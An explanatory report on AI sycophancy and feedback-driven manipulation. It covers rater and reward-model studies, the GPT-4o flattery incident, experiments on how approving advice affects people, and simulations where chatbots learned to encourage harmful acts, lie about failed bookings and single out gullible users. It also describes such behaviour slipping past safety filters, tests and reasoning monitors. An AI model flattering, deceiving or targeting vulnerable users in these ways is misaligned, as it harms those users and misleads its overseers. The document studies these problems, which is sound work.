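Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. A supportive answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same false belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. The researchers conjecture that this kind of rating produces more sycophantic models, but they did not test it.

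### Evidence from the assistants of 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five early assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user said they were unsure. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real author when asked.

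To find out whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

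Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, comparing its scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not. The agreeing answer scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

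The 95% figure overstates the appeal of agreement because the researchers selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score, then compared it with a short human-written correction that gave no explanation. The 45% figure is more worrying because the correction in that comparison was a good one.

Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves and were not allowed to look anything up. Their mistakes therefore probably reflect the difficulty of recognizing a persuasive falsehood more than any pleasure in being agreed with, though a chatbot can exploit either weakness.

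Some forms of sycophancy rose while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning against this reward model. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't have been the only cause.

### How strongly raters favor agreement

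Two studies from 2026 measured the preference for agreement more precisely. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the best-scoring of many answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. Although the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, a chatbot trained on them would still learn to agree with a large minority of errors.

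Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at the human choices directly, in three data sets. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, paid workers chose answers as if the requests were their own. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

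| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the apparent preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers, because people who make a valid claim should hear that they are right. Ties were also the most common result in all three data sets. These findings weaken the simple account that people reward flattery everywhere and chatbots learn to supply it.

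The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people favored agreement most strongly for invalid claims about morals and relationships. This roughly fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts. Their preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did. But the data sets differ in their users, topics and instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt.

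Even raters who favor agreement only when it is deserved could train a model to agree too readily. If most claims in the data are valid, the model may learn that agreement is generally rewarded and agree with invalid claims too.

### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company trains ChatGPT's models. Training combines several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape how the models behave.

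The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

Adding a signal can have this effect even if none of the old ones changes. OpenAI did not publish its weights, but an invented example shows how it works. A user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and training compares two possible answers:

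| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The primary signal favors the frank answer throughout. Once thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total, training reinforces praise instead.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results with users, and later called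 this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the flattery because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to flatter its users would likely do well. Amazon's checkout tests had a similar flaw, because they counted customers who had joined Prime by mistake as successes. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison considers OpenAI's biggest failure to be trusting its metrics over its testers' judgment.

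After the release, ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

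OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first and describe known limitations in its release notes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the incident, had also promised to revise how the company uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

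It is less certain how much of the flattery the thumbs ratings caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that repeats the training without the new signal. The update also changed the model's default personality, which could have contributed. The two statements leave some doubt about what was new. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally taught its models, while the later account describes them as an additional reward signal in this update. Both can be true if earlier training used the ratings in some other way.

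### How flattering advice affects people

Flattery can leave users worse off even if they enjoy it, though it doesn't necessarily. The best evidence that it can comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in *Science* on March 26, 2026.

They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. The models also approved of the user's behavior in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, even though the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong in every case. For statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' average approval rate was 47%.

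These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, so a model that usually avoided taking sides could still have a high rate. For a typical model, 885 of the replies to the 3,027 requests for advice counted. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to the version that Cheng and colleagues posted in 2025. The people who wrote them are probably blunter than a friend would be.

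Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested what approval does to people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of the behavior or criticized it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to approve about as often as leading commercial models did or to disapprove. Participants then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. On a seven-point scale, approval changed the average ratings by:

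| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants who received approval felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict than those who received criticism. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these judgments. Approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which is likely one reason for the effect.

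People still rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. If a company trained a chatbot on ratings like these, or on whether users return, it would reward the advice that made people less willing to apologize.

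Whether this meets the definition of exploitation depends on what the users wanted. Those who only wanted comfort got it. But participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many thought they were getting an impartial opinion. These users rated the chatbot highly because it flattered them instead of giving the impartial opinion they wanted.

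The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the live chat, nobody checked who had been in the wrong, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single conversation. Someone who kept losing arguments with their partner might eventually stop trusting the chatbot that always took their side. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help in that case, but not if people never notice the damage.

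### Imitation, warmth and other explanations

Preference training is one possible source of sycophancy, but base models could also learn it by imitating human writing, in which people often defer to one another. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished releases. Their main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind leading chatbots.

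They found two behaviors with different origins. The first appears when a claim such as "I think the answer is B" comes before the question. The claim made every base model more likely to answer B, and it had more influence when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Finished models ranked the sources in almost the same order as base models. Even a sentence that only mentioned option B had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so part of the effect is a response to seeing the letter and is unrelated to pleasing anyone.

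The second behavior is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers after being told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", especially the answers they held most firmly. Every model with further training changed its answers more often than its base model did. Even for the fifth of answers they held most firmly, these models gave up their answer between 6% and 52% of the time.

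This later training includes supervised fine-tuning, and the behavior was already present after that stage, before any preference training. Preference training made the model give in less in Tülu 3 and more in OLMo 2, two model families whose developers released each training stage. A model could learn to back down by imitating example conversations in which a polite assistant apologizes, without any reward for agreement.

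Another possibility is that developers ask for warmth and get agreement along with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. They also tested the effect of the written instructions that developers often give a language model when it rates answers in place of people. The researchers wrote instructions that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness, then trained a small model on the resulting ratings. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, a modest effect even though the researchers had picked the values most likely to cause trouble. But the result shows how a chatbot could become more sycophantic without any person having preferred a sycophantic answer.

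OpenAI reduced much of the flattery by changing the system prompt, so the chatbot's instructions also affect how much it flatters. This doesn't mean that a bad system prompt caused the flattery, since an instruction not to flatter can suppress a habit that came from training.

The evidence partly supports the claim that chatbots learn to flatter from their raters. Some of their deference comes from the original training text, and some of their tendency to back down comes from example conversations. Preference training can strengthen or weaken these tendencies, depending on what the ratings favor. GPT-4o was already in use when the update made it noticeably more flattering, so imitation of old training text is a poor explanation for the change. The new reward signal is a better explanation, and the adjusted personality may also have contributed.

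### Sycophancy in newer models

Developers have known about the problem for years, but it has not gone away. Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, according to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a November 2026 article on the Russian site TechInsider. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, typically about 16 months after researchers first described them. The newest models hardly ever invented references, for example. Only three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

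Counting how often a model changes its answers can mislead in both directions. A high rate may reflect ignorance more than sycophancy, because a model may abandon an answer under pressure when it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could fail for different reasons. A Llama model's failures came mainly from gaps in its knowledge, while a Qwen model mostly gave up answers despite having the relevant knowledge. A low rate can reflect resistance to correction, since Yao and colleagues point out that later training makes models hold all their answers more firmly, including wrong ones that a user is trying to correct.

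Personalization may be making the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a set of messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Adding a user profile before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different user, while a long passage of neutral analysis lowered it slightly. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from the social setting rather than from information about the particular user. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A profile can also contain clues that a user is easy to influence, and models trained on simulated users have learned to single out such people.

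## Chatbots trained on simulated users that target the susceptible

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether a chatbot would learn whom to manipulate. They rewarded chatbots for thumbs-up ratings, and the chatbots learned to encourage gambling, drug use and theft. When only 2% of users would give a thumbs-up to such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize those users and treated the other 98% properly.

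### The simulated users and the training loop

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot never had to face the same one twice. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually stood in for the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability $\hat P(k)$ that this model gave to each:

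$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,\hat P(k)$$

The rating model's written instructions described what the user wanted. In one set of conversations about overspending, for example, the user wanted the chatbot to approve of it.

In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, each one or two replies long. Out of every 160, the ten with the highest ratings became thumbs-up examples and the ten with the lowest became thumbs-down examples. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. Unlike the comparisons in RLHF, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the thumbs ratings that companies collect for free. The updated chatbot then started a new batch, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The simulated users followed the same instructions throughout, so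 none of them learned to distrust the chatbot.

### What the chatbots learned

Williams and colleagues built four environments. At first, every user in them gave ratings that a chatbot could raise by harmful means.

| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage it |
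| Booking-assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

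Before training, the model mostly behaved well, except for some of its replies in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on how to avoid getting caught.

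The speed surprised the researchers, because KTO has no special way to search for new tactics and can only strengthen what the model already happens to write. Small differences between fairly harmless early replies were apparently enough for training to push the model toward higher reward.

The false booking clearly exploits the user, who wanted a ticket and doesn't have one. It works on everyone because no user can see the error. Encouraging gambling works only on people who reward it, and many people who ask a therapist for help would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reran therapy-talk with a mixed population of simulated users.

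### Recognizing 2% of users

In the mixed version, the chatbot received notes about each user, as if it remembered earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users, whom the researchers call "gameable", as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. The susceptible users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the behavior, while the others gave high ratings when it advised against it.

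Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while still advising the others appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible share shrank.

Some invented ratings show why targeting pays. Suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and caution 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and caution 8:

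| Policy | Average rating when 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Caution everyone | 7.90 |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 8.02 |

Targeting is the best response to this population. It adds only 0.12 to the average, but nothing in the reward counts against it.

The notes alone could change the chatbot's behavior. When a user who had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to use it, the trained model strongly advised against it. After the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot's guidance and treated its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

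### How an average hides the harm

A developer who measures how often a chatbot gives harmful advice usually reports one figure for all users. If the chatbot fails half of the susceptible 2% and nobody else, that figure is

$$0.02 \times 50\% + 0.98 \times 0\% = 1\%$$

A second chatbot that gives harmful advice to a random 1.5% of users would look worse than the first by overall failure rate, although no group of its users faces anything close to a 50% risk. Someone who tests the first chatbot on 100 randomly chosen users has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, yet in a million conversations with the same population, that chatbot would give harmful advice about 10,000 times.

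A standard safety test can miss even that 1%, because its questions usually don't include notes about a gullible user. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a model receives a particular signal. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but this behavior came from ordinary training on ratings.

### Safety training and filters

The first attempt to prevent the harm was to mix ordinary safety training into each round, using two public collections of human judgments about safe and helpful answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

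They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general question about whether the chatbot's replies were harmful
- a long list of principles to check the replies against
- a five-point harm score, with everything above 2 discarded
- the general question again, but with the harmful conversations used as thumbs-down examples instead of discarded

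Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and combining the better ones didn't add up their benefits.

In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) gives the example of a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival and was told that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start. A user would eventually discover a false booking but might never suspect this advice. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since the ratings still reward manipulation after a filter removes one form of it.

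The filter failed for two reasons. In booking-assistance and action-advice, it missed much of the subtler manipulation, even though in booking-assistance it had access to the failed booking and its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the remaining borderline ones. If slightly more encouraging replies always earn slightly higher ratings, a model can probably learn that trend and extend it to replies the filter would flag.

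### What standard tests and written reasoning showed

Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models three standard tests. Two were the quiz and feedback tests from the 2023 study of sycophancy in early assistants, and the third counted toxic completions of unfinished sentences.

The test scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user in training was susceptible. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. Mixing in safety training improved models' scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer for its users. A company could therefore add safety training, see its scores improve and wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

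The learned habits often carried over to new topics and sometimes to other environments. A chatbot trained on action-advice, for instance, consistently lied about bookings. The tests therefore missed harm that was not limited to the exact situations used in training. Language models that read the therapy and political conversations directly could recognize the harm, but only when the conversations resembled those in training.

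To see how a trained model would justify its advice, the researchers asked it to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The model almost always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. According to the notes in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine. The model advised against taking it in only one of 20 replies. In another reply, it reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Occasionally it wrote openly about exploiting the user's weaknesses.

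Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers had to prompt this model forcefully to get an explanation, so the examples are weak evidence of a deliberate plan. They are better evidence that a model's reasoning can mislead a checker. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found similar self-justification on other tasks. A small monitoring model that saw it sometimes approved answers that the monitor had correctly rejected without the reasoning.

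### How realistic the simulation was

The chatbots never interacted with real people, and some of the environments made harmful behavior unusually rewarding. In action-advice, users who went ahead with the harmful act had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The booking chatbot's instructions said that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. This nearly describes the loophole, although a company could easily write something similar to keep technical messages from customers.

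Simulated users may also be too easy to influence. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared them with people and found that simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response and grew more so, while people grew only slightly more sycophantic. This matters most in action-advice, where the simulated user reacts to the chatbot and decides what to do. Therapy-talk used a single reply, so its result depends mainly on whether some real people would give the same ratings.

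Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of users would have to be susceptible for a chatbot to learn to target them. Their 2% result supports this, provided that the chatbot can tell who those people are. They also cited an experiment with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in that experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they fixed the bugs for one of the tasks, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll is also an author of the simulation study.

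Better simulations may help. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users built from 516 psychotherapy cases, which model how psychological factors interact to shape what a person says. These users exposed safety failures in long conversations between AI systems and vulnerable people. But a more realistic simulation can't establish how often real people would reward harmful advice.

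### Weaker cues

A note that calls someone gullible is a much clearer signal than most chatbots would get. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other signals, with susceptible users making up half of the population:

| How susceptible users differed from the others | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clearly, in what they wrote | The chatbot learned harmful behavior faster than with the notes |
| Barely, in what they wrote | It struggled to tell them apart after one message but managed with a longer conversation |
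| Only in how they responded during the conversation | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others |
| In favorite color, red instead of blue | It learned harmful behavior faster than with the notes |

The color result shows that the cue can be unrelated to gullibility. An explicit warning about a gullible user may even have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful. The 20% figure shows that a chatbot that can't identify its targets reliably also harms some people who never rewarded it.

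These experiments don't show that weak cues would be enough to find a 2% minority. With the invented ratings above, encouragement gets a higher average rating only if a user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If half of users are susceptible, any cue that is more common among them than among the rest is enough, but if only 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common. The notes could provide such a cue, and months of remembered conversations might, but one ambiguous message probably wouldn't.

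### Larger models

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to Llama. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined size more systematically in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the environments, with half of the users susceptible. Notes still identified these users in therapy-talk, but in the other two environments the chatbot had to infer which users were susceptible from cues in their writing, such as how strongly they seemed to want approval.

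The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to susceptible users than to others. The table gives the rank correlation between this gap and two properties of the models. A positive number means that the gap tended to be larger in models with more of the property.

| Environment | Number of parameters | Safety score on a sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 | +0.31 |
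| Action-advice | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political-questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models were safer in therapy-talk but more harmful in the other two environments. When the researchers told the action-advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models were no longer more harmful. When they also added explicit notes about vulnerable users and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern came close to the one in therapy-talk. Larger models seem to respond better to an obvious reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a user's subtle wish for approval.

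Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in therapy-talk as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harm. Safety training may have protected models better here than in the study by Williams and colleagues because the two studies selected training data differently. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so training could strengthen only what a model wrote fairly often. The earlier method picked replies with extreme ratings from a large batch, so a single rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it was rated very highly.

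Most of the safety tests examined did not predict which models would become harmful. The sycophancy test did, but only where the chatbot had to work out what the user wanted to hear. A model's harmfulness before training was also a poor predictor. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of one model all started with no gap, but the smallest became far more harmful than the other two.

The largest models in these experiments are small compared with the leading chatbots of 2026. The results give no simple reason to expect larger models to be safer, especially when the cues are subtle.

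### Ratings from real users

The best evidence on whether real people reward potentially harmful replies comes from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million of these conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At least 31,000, or about 2%, showed moderate or severe vulnerability. The smallest group in the simulation was also about 2% of users, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a person in crisis doesn't necessarily reward bad advice.

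The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over important personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases were more common when users were more vulnerable.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Thumbs-up ratings were much less common than average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, often because the users already regretted what they had done. Ratings may therefore reward harm unless users notice it before they rate the conversation.

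This supports the simulation's assumption that some real users reward replies that may be bad for them. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because people chose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also did not simply copy the users' preference. When the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite these problems, the share of problematic replies barely changed.

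Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on companion apps that are among the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Those apps also attract people looking for emotional support, so the pattern doesn't show that the training was responsible.

None of this shows that a deployed chatbot has learned to single out susceptible users. Claude's riskier conversations involved vulnerable people more often, but that may be because people in a crisis ask for different things. To test for targeting, researchers would have to compare a chatbot's replies to the same request from users who differ only in how susceptible they seem.

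## Training objectives that do not reward exploiting people

When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of a chatbot's training data, the chatbot sometimes switched to subtler manipulation, because the simulated users' ratings still rewarded manipulation. A more thorough remedy is to change what training rewards. One way is to rank a feed by what people say they want. Another is Advantage Alignment, which credits a bargaining agent for helping partners who have treated it well. Other proposals keep a reward such as clicks or ratings but change which of an action's effects on people count toward it.

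### Using habits and changing them

A recommender earns a click only if the person clicks, so its expected reward depends on the person as well as the item:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = P(\text{click} \mid a_t, z_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the item the system shows and $z_t$ is the person's current state (their habits, tastes and beliefs). Reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that raises this number, whether by showing a better item or a misleading headline.

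A system can profit from people's existing habits, as a companion app does when it uses their politeness to prolong a goodbye. It can also change people so that they become more profitable. This second strategy benefits the system only over time, and an example with two rounds is enough to show how.

Suppose a recommender shows a person one item in each round. The person clicks item A with probability 0.5 whenever it appears. They click item B with probability 0.4 the first time, but seeing it gives them a taste for it, and they click it with probability 0.8 the next time. The table gives the expected number of clicks, along with a variant in which B starts at 0.6 and still rises to 0.8:

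| Items shown | B starts at 0.4 | B starts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, then B | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B, then A | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B, then B | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If B starts at 0.4, a short-sighted learner, which considers only the current round, shows A both times and earns 1.0. A far-sighted learner shows B both times and earns 1.2, because it gives up 0.1 in the first round to gain 0.3 in the second. Penalizing changes in the person's taste can make the far-sighted learner show A instead. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, showing B twice is worth $1.2 - 0.4\lambda$, which is less than 1.0 when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

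If B starts at 0.6, short-sightedness no longer helps. The short-sighted learner shows B immediately because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the person's taste shifts anyway. A penalty can still prevent this, but its weight has to exceed 1.5, because the shift is now only 0.2 and showing B twice earns 0.3 more than the best alternative, A followed by B.

These numbers don't show whether the change is bad for the person. B could be a gambling game or a style of music that takes some getting used to.

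### Short-sighted learners that still change people

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that training a system to maximize only the next click may not stop it from changing its users to get more clicks later.

One test puts learners in a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that considers only the present should always defect, although always cooperating would earn more overall. Cooperation is therefore a warning sign, because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward for later reward despite its short-sighted objective.

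Simple learners defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring ones. Each learner's objective still ignored the future, but learners that happened to cooperate scored better, so copying spread cooperation.

Even without this selection, a standard algorithm called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It seldom changed its move between rounds, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It therefore rated cooperation about as good as defection, although defecting always gave a higher reward in the current round.

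A company could create the same selection pressure without noticing. It might train several versions of a feed to predict the next click, run them for three months and keep the version with the most active users. That comparison would favor any version that had made its users more profitable, even though such changes played no part in how each version was trained.

In a simulated news recommender, selecting the best learners produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The recommender could gain accuracy by changing both who used the service and what they liked. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

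Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that changes one group of users moves to another copy before it can benefit. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

### A penalty for shifting preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate, before a recommender is released, how it would change people's preferences. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. The model estimates each person's preferences and predicts how those preferences would change under a new recommender. A company can then train the new recommender on simulated users and penalize it for the changes it causes.

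Nobody can list every acceptable change, so Carroll and colleagues chose two reference points that seemed fairly safe. One is the person's preferences at the start. The other is the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\, x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u^{\text{random}}_t \right]$$

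where $x_t$ is the item the person chose, $u_t$ is their current preferences, $u_0$ is their starting preferences and $u^{\text{random}}_t$ is their preferences under random items. Each product measures how well the item fits those preferences, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. An item that appeals only to tastes the recommender has created does well on the first term and badly on the others.

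The researchers tested this on simulated users who became more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions, which gave a far-sighted recommender a reason to push them there. Average scores were:

| Recommender | Fit with current preferences | Fit with starting preferences | Fit with preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
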